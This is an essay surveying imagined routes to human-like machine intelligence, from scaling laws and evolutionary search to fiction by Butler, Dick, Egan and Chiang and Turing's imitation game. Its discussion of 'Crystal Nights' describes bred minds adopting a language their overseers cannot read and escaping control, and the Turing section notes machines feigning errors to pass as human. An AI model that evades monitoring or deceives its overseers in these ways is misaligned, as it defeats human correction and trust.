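# Brain Emulation, Artificial Evolution and Selection for Human-Seeming Behaviour: Imagined Routes to Human-Like Machine Intelligence

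## What the alternatives to scaling up were

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The main route towards it so far has been scaling up, or improving a neural network mainly by giving it more parameters, data and computing power. As alternatives, novelists, philosophers and engineers proposed copying a brain, building hardware that works like one, repeating evolution inside a computer, or breeding programs until people mistook them for human.

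In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to define AGI more precisely, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These scores are dated, since much stronger models have followed.

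### Scaling up

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. In a language model, the formula takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, computes an error, called the loss, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. It does this over billions or trillions of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data and computing grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then fitted a formula to more than 400 models. Besiroglu,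 Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated its constants, because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. For N parameters and D tokens their version, with the constants rounded, is

$$\text{loss} = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.53, which is about the uncertainty of choosing the next token from 12 or 13 equally likely ones. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes roughly a hundred times the computing and lowers the loss to 2.13, or a choice among eight or nine. Another tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.96, or a choice among seven. In this formula, no amount of scaling brings the loss below 1.82. The gains shrink, but anyone can calculate them before paying for the training.

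The forecasts hold up well in practice. Marin's *About Delphi* (2026), which describes a family of openly released models, reports that a formula fitted to the smaller ones predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using a three-hundredth of the computing. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that such laws, unlike those of physics, may not be universal.

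A low loss shows only that a network predicts text well, and researchers still argue about why general ability should come with it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports one explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. He argues that predicting the next word requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a network that masters the task can do an open-ended range of other things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, is unconvinced, and thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in AI capability came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing during initial training, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training afterwards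 and from extra computing at the time of use.

By November 2026 this route had led most of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a professor of entrepreneurship who had tried Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 judged it "almost" AGI for work done on a computer. When asked for original research, the model picked a question about company filing fees, found public data and wrote a paper that would have taken a person months. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis after every criticism and never removed anything. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in the same month AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Executives at Nvidia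 and OpenAI had already declared in September that AGI was here. Neither defined the term, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

### Four other routes

Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would then trace the connections between neurons, and a large computer would run the resulting map together with models of each type of neuron.

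Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), and usually communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Their designers borrow the brain's way of computing without copying any particular brain. This route can overlap with scaling up, since *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) finds that language models built from spiking neurons also scale predictably.

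Evolutionary search means making many varied candidates, keeping those that score highest, varying them again and repeating. The candidates may be programs, neural networks or simulated animals. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, and proponents hoped that a faster, artificial version could do it again.

Selection for human-seeming behaviour is an evolutionary search in which programs survive if people judge them to seem human. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must say whether the other party is a human or a machine. This kind of selection uses that judgement to breed programs instead of to test them. It can happen without anyone intending it, if people throw out the programs they recognise as machines and somebody copies and varies the rest.

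### How earlier authors listed the routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might wake up together with their users; people and computers might become so closely linked that each pair counted as one superhuman mind; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge did not distinguish between methods of achieving the first. He relied on steady improvement in hardware, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and expected many false starts in developing the software. He also imagined the researchers protesting afterwards that they had been "just tweaking some parameters", which roughly describes training a neural network.

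In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) divided the methods of creating machine intelligence into brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming (writing the program from scratch, perhaps with a database of world knowledge) and machine learning, in which a simple initial system improves through exposure to the right environment. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out any of the others. He also noted that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he called simulated evolution the most plausible way to create an intelligence that could improve itself.

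Bostrom's article in The Conversation lists five alternatives: mathematics worked out from first principles, brute force with genetic algorithms (a kind of evolutionary search), "neuromorphic AI", whole brain emulation, and enhancing human beings so that they would be better at creating machine intelligence. By "neuromorphic AI" he meant software that borrows principles from the brain, a looser idea than neuromorphic hardware. He preferred mathematics to brute force or borrowing from the brain because it would oblige programmers to understand what they were making. The five pathways in his book *Superintelligence*, which *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* presents as a diagram, are broader: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

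None of these lists includes selection for human-seeming behaviour, and scaling up hardly appears in them. Chalmers lists machine learning as one of four routes but gives it no special weight. Perhaps the closest Bostrom's article comes to scaling up is a remark, under brute force, that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent replace mathematical insight.

### The existence proof and the doubt behind it

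All these hopes rest on one argument, the existence proof. Human brains are physical systems with human-level intelligence, and evolution produced them without foresight, so it must be possible to build human-level intelligence. Chalmers turned each half of this into a separate argument, one from copying the brain and one from repeating evolution.

The obvious way to resist the argument is to deny that the brain is wholly a physical mechanism. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, still thought the evidence favoured a mechanical brain, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled. One can also accept the argument but object that the existence of brains doesn't show when a machine will match them or how much it will cost. Similarly, the Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, but nobody can work out from it when the first commercial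 fusion power station will open.

The argument also doesn't support the four routes equally. It supports emulation most, because emulation copies the brain, which is known to work. Evolutionary search is modelled on a process that worked once, but over an enormous stretch of time and on a whole planet. Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain's components, but the existence proof is about brains complete with their wiring. Selection for human-seeming behaviour has the least support, because there is no case in nature of judges who were already intelligent breeding intelligence into something else by keeping whatever fooled them.

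These routes all rest on the doubt that anyone understood intelligence well enough to write it as a program. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, and wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 1993, Vinge thought it should be easier to build on human minds than to start by "figuring out first what we really are". *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, called it embarrassing that people do not know what they mean by "intelligence".

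This doubt is a strong objection to direct programming. It was more of a motive for pursuing the four alternatives, since each was supposed to produce a working design that no person has to write. Scaling up has the same aim and has largely achieved it. The training program sets the models' parameters, and their inner workings remain poorly understood. But every route still requires some understanding. Somebody emulating a brain must know which details of a neuron can safely be left out, a chip designer must know which ones to build in, and somebody running an evolutionary search must know what to reward.

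### An evolutionary search in miniature

A toy example shows how much the outcome depends on the reward. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, each bit a 0 or a 1. The population is the set of candidates that exist at one time, here four strings. The fitness function is the score that decides which candidates survive to be copied and varied. Here it counts the ones in a string, so scores run from 0 to 8. Mutation is a random change in copying, here the flip of a single bit. In every round, the program keeps the two highest scorers, deletes the other two, and replaces them with one mutated copy of each survivor.

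| Generation | Population, with scores | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110010 (4), 00010110 (3), 01001000 (2), 10000001 (2) | 4 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 10110010 (4), 00010110 (3), 11110010 (5), 00000110 (2) | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 11110010 (5), 10110010 (4), 11110011 (6), 10111010 (5) | 6 | 5 |

Between the first and second generations, a helpful mutation changed the second digit of 10110010 from zero to one. A harmful one changed the fourth digit of 00010110 from one to zero, and the next round of selection removed the damaged copy. By the third generation the average score had nearly doubled, although the program had no instruction to favour ones over zeros when it copied strings.

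Only the fitness function gives the search direction. Suppose it gave one point to 11111111 and nothing to any other string. All four strings in the first generation would score zero, the program would have to pick survivors at random, and the search would be no better than guessing. Eight bits allow only 256 strings, but a hundred bits allow about 10³⁰. An evolutionary search therefore needs a score that rewards partial success. It is easy to describe a string halfway to all ones, but much harder to describe a program halfway to general intelligence, or to measure that progress with little enough computation to do so millions of times.

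### Three questions for every case

The routes differ in where their design information comes from. The toy search gets it from the fitness function. An emulation would get it from the scan of one brain, and a neuromorphic chip from what neuroscientists know about neurons in general. A language model gets it from text that people wrote. The amount of information also differs enormously. A judge's verdict of "human" or "machine" carries at most one bit per conversation. A language model with a loss of 2.53 receives between three and four bits from each token on average, though some of that is noise, and it trains on billions of tokens.

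The copying or selecting may be done by a microscope with tracing software, an engineer, a program that ranks scores, or a crowd of people who do not know that they are selecting anything. What each of these misses or favours affects the result. A microscope that misses a kind of connection produces an emulation without it, and judges who favour jokes and spelling mistakes will select programs that joke and misspell.

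To check whether a brain emulation had worked, one could compare the emulated animal's behaviour with that of the living animal. In an evolutionary search, a high score shows only that the candidate is good at whatever the score measures. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that there was a mind inside. Chalmers set that dispute aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. Even by that standard, it would be hard to tell whether selection for human-seeming behaviour had worked, because the same kind of judgement would be used both to select the program and to test it. An independent check would have to test for something other than seeming human.

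## Evolving machines in fiction, from Samuel Butler to Greg Egan

Within a year of the publication of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by comparing it to the history of boats. Owners fit a new rudder or rig, keep the boats that best suit each use and let the others wear out, until one primitive boat has given rise to scows, skiffs and sloops. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, calls this perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Gray had to add "if boats could engender", since boats have no offspring. Later writers who took up the idea each had to decide what would copy the machines and what would select among them.

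### Customers and fuel

In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. People keep making the machines that serve them well and stop making the rest. His example was the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to prefer watches, clocks would go extinct.

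In his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving even though nobody meant to breed them. A customer wants to know the time and a watchmaker wants to sell watches, but Butler thought the improvements would still add up. Engineers were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to serve machines one day as intellect had served humans. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would probably live comfortably, because the machines would still need people to feed, repair and build them. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and adds that if people can't do this, their servitude has already begun. Commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him.

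The letter grew into the novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Butler recalled in the preface that it was the first part of the book he wrote. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", take up the objection that machines do not reproduce. Butler replied that nearly all machines are made by other machines. Flowers need bees to reproduce, and only some of the ants in a colony breed, yet nobody doubts that flowers and ants are alive. He argued that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal, so we should look for reproduction in the whole industrial system. He also described selection more darkly than in the letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that machines in *Erewhon* evolve like parasites, by exploiting people's preference for material over spiritual interests, and that manufacturers spend enormous effort on making them "breed better and better".

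Butler was right that selection doesn't need a planner. Manufacturers copy what sells and drop what doesn't. But he assumed, without much argument, that this selection leads towards a mind. Buyers reward a watch for keeping time, and a watch can become perfect at that without becoming any cleverer. Butler predicted that machines would become a superior race by extrapolating from the speed of their recent progress, and called the outcome "simply a question of time".

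Around 1867, Alfred Marshall, who later helped found neoclassical economics, presented "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge as a thought experiment about how much of the mind one could explain mechanically. The machine he described had a brain made of many wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a loose band, so that turning one would then turn the other unless something resisted and made the band slip. Each time the two moved together again, the band would tighten. The machine would thus come to associate things that tended to happen together, and it could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall added a second layer of similar machinery, which he called the Cerebrum, to let the machine work through sequences of future events before acting.

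Marshall also supposed that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, so selection would depend on getting fuel rather than on human wishes. Marshall thought natural selection might even favour machines that cooperated, communicated and felt sympathy for one another. His proposal is more complete than Butler's because it includes what happens inside the machine. Each machine learns during its lifetime, and selection then acts on lineages. But Marshall never explained how a machine made of wheels and bands could build another, and few people outside the club knew of the paper until it appeared in print in 1994.

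### Machines that design their successors

American magazine fiction of the twentieth century often dropped accidental variation. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces this change through several stories. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans live peacefully alongside intelligent machines until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight the invaders, which leads to the design of a better one, and so on for several rounds. The last machine in the series drives off the invaders, but by then it is the only species left on Earth. Two surviving humans take comfort in how quickly machines advance, making leaps overnight when flesh needed thousands of years for one step.

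Despite its title, the story describes something closer to engineering than to evolution. The war tests each machine, but the next one is designed rather than produced by copying errors. This explains why the machines improve so quickly, but it also hides a difficulty. A machine that designs a better mind than its own must know what would make a mind better, whereas a search by mutation can work without that understanding. Campbell simply gave his machines the knowledge they needed.

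Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) also has machines that design themselves, but makes the test much more specific. Near the end of a long war between East and West, the Western side has built small robots that kill soldiers. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so automatic factories repair and build them, and eventually design new models. Literariness' *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Life* lists the sequence: moving blades, then a helpless child, a wounded soldier and an attractive woman. The later models look human because this helps them kill. A sentry who would shoot at a moving blade may let a lost child into the bunker.

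Dick's battlefield selects for human-seeming behaviour, and the soldiers who judge it do not know that they are improving the robots. When they mistake a model for a human and let it through, the factories make more of it. Such a judge may demand little. The child robot has to be convincing only until it gets through a door, and it manages this with a teddy bear and a few repeated pleas. Nothing in that situation rewards the factories for giving it a child's understanding. When a character wonders whether the robots are humanity's successors, the evidence in front of him is their skill at disguise and slaughter. In the last scene he finds that the varieties have begun making weapons to use against each other.

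### Minds bred on purpose

In the stories discussed so far, human-like machines are a by-product. Other writers imagined characters who deliberately evolve minds because designing them had proved too hard. According to Literariness, a cyberneticist in Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* reasons this way and decides that robots will get smarter only if they build copies of themselves through a process that includes mutation and selection.

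Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941) features living creatures instead of machines, but it set the pattern for stories about an experimenter with a private world. Kidder, a biochemist who finds human science too slow, creates tiny beings called Neoterics, which live and breed so quickly that he can watch many generations. He keeps them in sealed enclosures on an island and changes the conditions so that only the more adaptable survive. Once they are intelligent, he sets them technical problems under threat of death and takes the solutions as his own inventions. When a banker tries to destroy the island, the Neoterics save it with an impenetrable shield. Sturgeon treated the killing mainly as an ingenious laboratory method. The plot depends on danger reliably producing invention, and on the creatures continuing to work for the man who endangers them.

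Stanisław Lem's "Non Serviam" (1971) is about what such creatures would owe their maker. It is written as a review of a nonexistent book by a Professor Dobb, who grows conscious, bodiless "personoids" in a purely mathematical world inside a computer. Dobb lets them develop without breeding them for any talent, and listens to their debates. One personoid argues that a creator who leaves his existence in doubt has no right to demand faith or love, so creatures should treat each other well for their own sake and owe the creator no service. Dobb agrees that they owe him nothing, but he expects that his university will one day make him switch off the machine because of the electricity bills, ending their world.

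Lem largely took for granted that computation could produce a conscious person. He used the story to make an argument about authority that would apply to any created mind, however it came about. Dobb hardly interferes and has culled nobody, yet he holds absolute power over beings who never agreed to depend on him.

### The procedure in "Crystal Nights"

The Australian writer Greg Egan put selection back at the centre in *Crystal Nights* (2008), which describes a complete programme for evolving human-level intelligence, with a budget, a timetable and a chief engineer. The billionaire Daniel Cliff begins with a computer, a block of crystal five centimetres square that calculates with light and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Julie Dehghani, the AI researcher he hopes to hire, tries it on problems whose steps can't run in parallel. It is just as fast on those, so it must be a single processor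 rather than a hidden network of them. Serial speed matters for evolution because a thousand ordinary computers can simulate a thousand populations side by side, but each population's generations must still run one after another.

Julie is impressed but says that AI is a maze, not a highway, so speed alone leads nowhere, and that she is held back by a lack of insight. Daniel answers that evolution got through the maze once without insight, and that he can refine its selection and aim its variation better. She refuses on moral grounds, and he hires Lucien Crace, who has a doctorate in genetic programming (the breeding of computer programs) and became known for a website of scientific-sounding excuses for eating badly.

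The simulated world, Sapphire, contains crab-like animals called Phites, whose bodies are made of beads that they can see and rearrange. Two parents make an infant by pooling their spare beads and sculpting them, partly by copying each other's bodies. A Phite can therefore pass on improvements that it picked up during its life or copied from another species. This makes variation in Daniel's world better aimed than on Earth, where, as Lucien says, no lemur ever dissected an eagle and stole its tricks.

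Daniel does the early selecting himself. When some blue Phites cut open a living pink one to learn how it breathes thin mountain air, he keeps both species, a few thousand animals in all, and has Lucien erase the other ten million. The survivors repopulate the planet at full speed until automated tools detect something new. If a line of development disappoints him, he rewinds to an earlier point and tries another. After eighteen months the Phites can work out what others know, even when it differs from what they know themselves. By the end of the second year they use tools, build shelters and grow plants, and are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees.

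But the Phites have no language, and the method now gets much crueller. Daniel and Lucien blight the main crops and offer new food that takes planning and cooperation to get, such as a plant that is edible only after complicated processing or a clever and vicious prey animal. The Phites repeatedly fail and starve. Lucien replaces each dead group with mutated cousins, and hundreds of millions of tribes die over some months. Daniel considers making starvation quicker but drops the idea when Lucien says it would shorten the period of intense motivation.

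The famine has the same flaw as the eight-bit search in which only a perfect string scored a point, because a tribe halfway to language may starve just like a tribe with none. Daniel eventually admits that the crystal has bought him the chance to "test one random mutation after another". The Phites then start talking, but Egan never says which mutation did it, or why this search succeeded when so many had failed. This unexplained success is the largest assumption in the plot, and it comes at the point where Julie had said that speed would not be enough.

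The crystal lets Phites think millions of times faster than people, but speed alone might not be enough either. At a million times human speed, two years of running time produce about two million years of history, and Daniel is trying to match three billion years of evolution on Earth. Even at ten million times, his steering and the copying of body plans would have to make up a factor of about 150, unless he began with already advanced animals, which Egan does not specify.

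Software translates the Phites' new language by reading their brains as well as their sounds, and Daniel finds "grief" in an index of its topics. He orders an end to death and, because the crystals can't hold an ever-growing population, to birth as well. From then on he selects ideas instead of bodies. A system that Lucien calls the Thought Police spreads the ideas Daniel likes, such as mathematics and improving one's own brain, and limits the spread of laments for the lost children.

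This works until the Phites improve their brains and adopt a denser language. After six months with an entire crystal and a dozen extra linguists, Lucien's team still can't read it. The inventors of the change had worked by trial and error, through thousands of small experiments on each other, and had written almost none of it down. Daniel arranges for about a quarter of the population to keep the old language, so that he can listen in on simplified explanations. He also recruits an informant, Primo, who has guessed that his world might be inside a computer. Primo asks why Daniel did not wait until he had the machine he needed, or stop time in Sapphire while he built it.

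In the last stage Daniel gives the Phites remote control of a laboratory in the real world, hoping they will build themselves a larger home, have children again and eventually make him immortal. Within a day they catch up with human particle physics. The Thought Police are guarding the data link, through which the Phites might upload themselves, but the Phites instead create a small new universe and take the crystals into it. The blast leaves Daniel with burns over most of his body. In hospital he starts thinking about a universe of his own and the workers he will need in it.

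The physics of the escape is fantasy, but Egan makes the loss of control plausible. For two years Daniel kept the creatures that were best at taking things apart, copying them, and getting past obstacles to food. He also wanted them to be grateful. He had told Julie that he could select for that, and she warned him that he might find "a bit of a trade-off". He never found a way to measure gratitude, and he lost the ability to read the creatures' thoughts just as those thoughts became dangerous to him. The plot is not evidence that such selection would have to end this way.

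### The moral objection

Daniel's scheme also revises an earlier book of Egan's. In his novel *Permutation City* (1994), which is mainly about people copied into software, intelligent life evolves inside a simulated world called the Autoverse. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers that he wrote in 2007, named his uncritical treatment of this idea as what he most regretted about the novel. Anyone who really did it, he now thought, would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". The objection, which Julie puts to Daniel over dinner in the story, has three premises and a conclusion:

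1. Long before an evolutionary search reaches a human-level mind, it produces creatures that can suffer.
2. The search makes progress by having most of those creatures fail, and for them failure means hunger, injury or death.
3. Nobody has the right to inflict suffering on that scale in order to bring other creatures into existence.
4. So nobody has the right to evolve a human-level mind in this way.

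One can resist the argument at the start by denying that the intermediate creatures feel anything. George Eliot had already imagined machines without consciousness taking over the planet in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), and if intelligence can evolve without feeling, a search for it need not hurt anyone. Daniel can't use this defence for long, because he wants conscious minds. He tells himself that the starving Phites have only shallow reflexes, but changes his mind when he reads translations of their conversations about dead children. The translation did not create their grief, so unless feeling began at the very moment his software could translate it, some of the tribes he starved had feelings too.

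Egan had worried about this ten years earlier. In an interview with Marisa O'Keeffe (1998), he said that people might unknowingly create conscious software and make it suffer greatly. He imagined laboratories replacing animal experiments with simulations, some of which turned out to feel as much pain as a lab rat.

The link between selection and suffering looks weaker to me than the rest. Deleting a string of bits hurts nothing, and one could set simulated animals puzzles, keep the best solvers, and pause the others without starving or hurting any of them. Daniel erases ten million Phites in an instant. Lucien insists that hunger drives them to innovate, but nobody in the story tests whether curiosity or play would work as well. Still, Egan's objection in *The Dust Theory* covers killing as well as pain. He accepted using evolutionary methods to produce specialised programs for simple tasks,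 but called it an abomination to "breed", assess and kill millions of sentient ones. A painless search would avoid the charge of cruelty, but it would still be debatable whether permanently stopping a sentient program wrongs it.

Daniel's other defences concern the right to inflict suffering at all. He asks Julie whether she isn't grateful to exist, in spite of what her ancestors went through. She is, but nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and humans could not have come into existence any other way. Her gratitude is also no evidence of how the creatures that died along the way would have felt, since only the survivors can be asked. When he argues that somebody worse will do it if he doesn't, she asks how his project would stop them. His only answer is that the winner of the race will be unstoppable. Egan rejected a similar argument in an interview with Russell Blackford (2009),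 saying it amazed him that some people wanted to hand the planet to a benign super-intelligent AI quickly, for fear of being enslaved by a malign one.

If such a race were real and Daniel could win it, his case would be stronger, because he could weigh the Phites' suffering against the enslavement of everybody else. But the story gives him little support. It turns out that Lucien, who has worked for him throughout, never believed in the war and stayed for the salary. Primo's suggestion of stopping time also undermines much of Daniel's claim that he had no choice, at least once he had creatures worth saving.

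Readers enjoyed seeing Daniel punished. One reviewer in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) compares him to Frankenstein and cheers the Phites on. The ending makes the story satisfying, but the moral argument doesn't need it, because just as many tribes would have starved if the Phites had loved Daniel and made him immortal.

### Raising a mind instead

While Daniel starves his Phites, Julie writes software for robots that play with coloured blocks beside human infants and learn to talk by imitating baby talk with adult volunteers. Daniel thinks she is wasting her talent. She would rather "spend a thousand years and get it right" than succeed in a decade with his methods.

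Ted Chiang based his novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) on that alternative. In it, a company sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from the people who look after them. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains them. When customers lose interest and the company closes, she and a few other owners go on raising theirs for years, teaching them to speak, read and get along with others. They raise only a small number of digients and cull none. Ana comes to believe that experience has no shortcut, and that giving a mind the common sense of someone who has spent twenty years in the world takes twenty years.

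That belief is the novella's main argument, and it has held up only in part. Language models have picked up a good deal of common sense in months of training, though they got it from text in which many people had written down what they learned over their lives. Chiang's plot also begins after the step that Daniel found hardest. The company already owns an artificial genome that grows into something able to learn from affection and example, and Chiang says little about how many failed genomes came before it.

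Raising digients one at a time doesn't free their owners from the problem of power either. An owner can suspend a digient, copy it, or restore it to an earlier state, erasing what it has learned since. When their virtual world goes out of fashion, moving the digients to a new one costs more than Ana's group can pay, and one firm that offers the money wants to sell copies of them as sexual partners. io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence* reprinted remarks in which Egan called it "incredibly daunting" to create a new kind of intelligence that is happy with its own place in the world. Chiang's owners are more patient than Daniel and far more affectionate, but after years of work they still can't promise their digients a place they would be happy with.

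## Turing's proposals of 1950: the imitation game and the child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested raising a machine like a child, sixty years before Chiang wrote about the idea. Most of the paper is about the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, which he offered as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" In the last few pages, he proposed making a machine that could play the game by writing a program for a simple "child machine" and then educating it. Turing also knew the older speculation about evolving machines, since his bibliography lists the machine chapters of Butler's *Erewhon*.

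### Earlier tests by conversation

Wikipedia's article *Turing test* traces the idea of judging a machine by its conversation back to Descartes. He wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words when touched, but would never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. By the 1940s, it was a science fiction convention that a human had to decide whether an alien or a computer was intelligent.

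In Stanley Weinbaum's story "A Martian Odyssey" (1934), a stranded astronaut named Jarvis meets a birdlike Martian, Tweel, who learns only a handful of English words. Tweel combines them so cleverly to explain the other creatures they meet that Jarvis has no doubt that Tweel is intelligent. Later, barrel-shaped creatures hurry past with carts, repeating Jarvis's greeting. He can't decide whether they are stupid or think very differently from people.

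Turing compared his imitation game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He had tried out a simpler version, using chess, in a 1948 report. One player faces either a weak human opponent or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. The player may find it quite difficult to tell which.

### The imitation game

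In the first version of the 1950 game, all three players are human. Player A is a man, player B is a woman, and the interrogator, C, can be either. C sits apart from the other two, knows them only as X and Y, and questions them by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal their sex. At the end, C must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C identify them wrongly, while the woman tries to help C, probably by telling the truth, although the man can also claim to be the woman.

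Turing then asked whether C would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. The standard is therefore the man's success rate, not a fixed percentage. If men passed as women in 30 games out of 100, a machine would have to cause 30 wrong decisions in 100 games to do as well.

Turing was not clear about whom the machine should imitate. Read literally, his first version has the machine pretend to be a woman, but a few pages later he gave B's part to a man. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing had the machine pretend to be a man in front of a jury. Each jury would judge many times and sometimes get a real man, so that nobody could play safe by always answering "machine". The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, doubts that Turing ever wanted to test whether a machine could impersonate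 a woman. He thinks the game between a man and a woman sets the score that the machine has to match.

Turing liked questions and answers because they separate intellectual abilities from physical ones and can cover almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying poetry was never a strong point. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

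Turing accepted that the imitation game was hard on machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, and a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's. Failing the game therefore proves little, and Turing's criterion applies only to a machine that plays well.

### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the game fairly well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Some organisers of later contests treated fooling 30 per cent of interrogators as a pass mark, but Turing meant the figure only as a forecast.

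Turing guessed how much storage would be needed from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of it. His figure was about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained, and some 6,000 times the capacity of the computer he was using in Manchester. He saw no need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The storage was available by the time he predicted, and an ordinary personal computer in 2000 had far more than he thought necessary, but programs that could converse well enough took longer to develop.

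Turing expected programming to be the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". With no days off and no mistakes, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, enough to fill the store he had in mind. He remarked that a quicker method seemed desirable.

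### The child machine

Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write a program for a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing the adult mind by hand. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case the program might be short. The machine would lack legs and perhaps eyes, but Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

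Nobody could expect to get the child right first time. An experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse. Turing compared this to evolution point by point:

| Turing's procedure | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the child machine | Mutations |
| Judgement of the experimenter | Natural selection |

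Turing gave two reasons why the procedure should be faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way of measuring an advantage, because a slightly better animal may still die young, while an intelligent experimenter can see the improvement directly. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. In the eight-bit search described earlier, this would mean looking at 10110010 and deliberately changing a zero to a one.

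The second advantage depends on understanding the machine, and Turing expected that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil. He thought this would apply most to the later education of a machine of proven design, so an experimenter might still be able to trace faults in the early attempts. Time is a harder problem, because Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If each candidate needed five years of lessons, fifty years would allow only ten generations, unless experimenters could tell from the first few lessons which machines were worth keeping.

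### Rewards, punishments and chance

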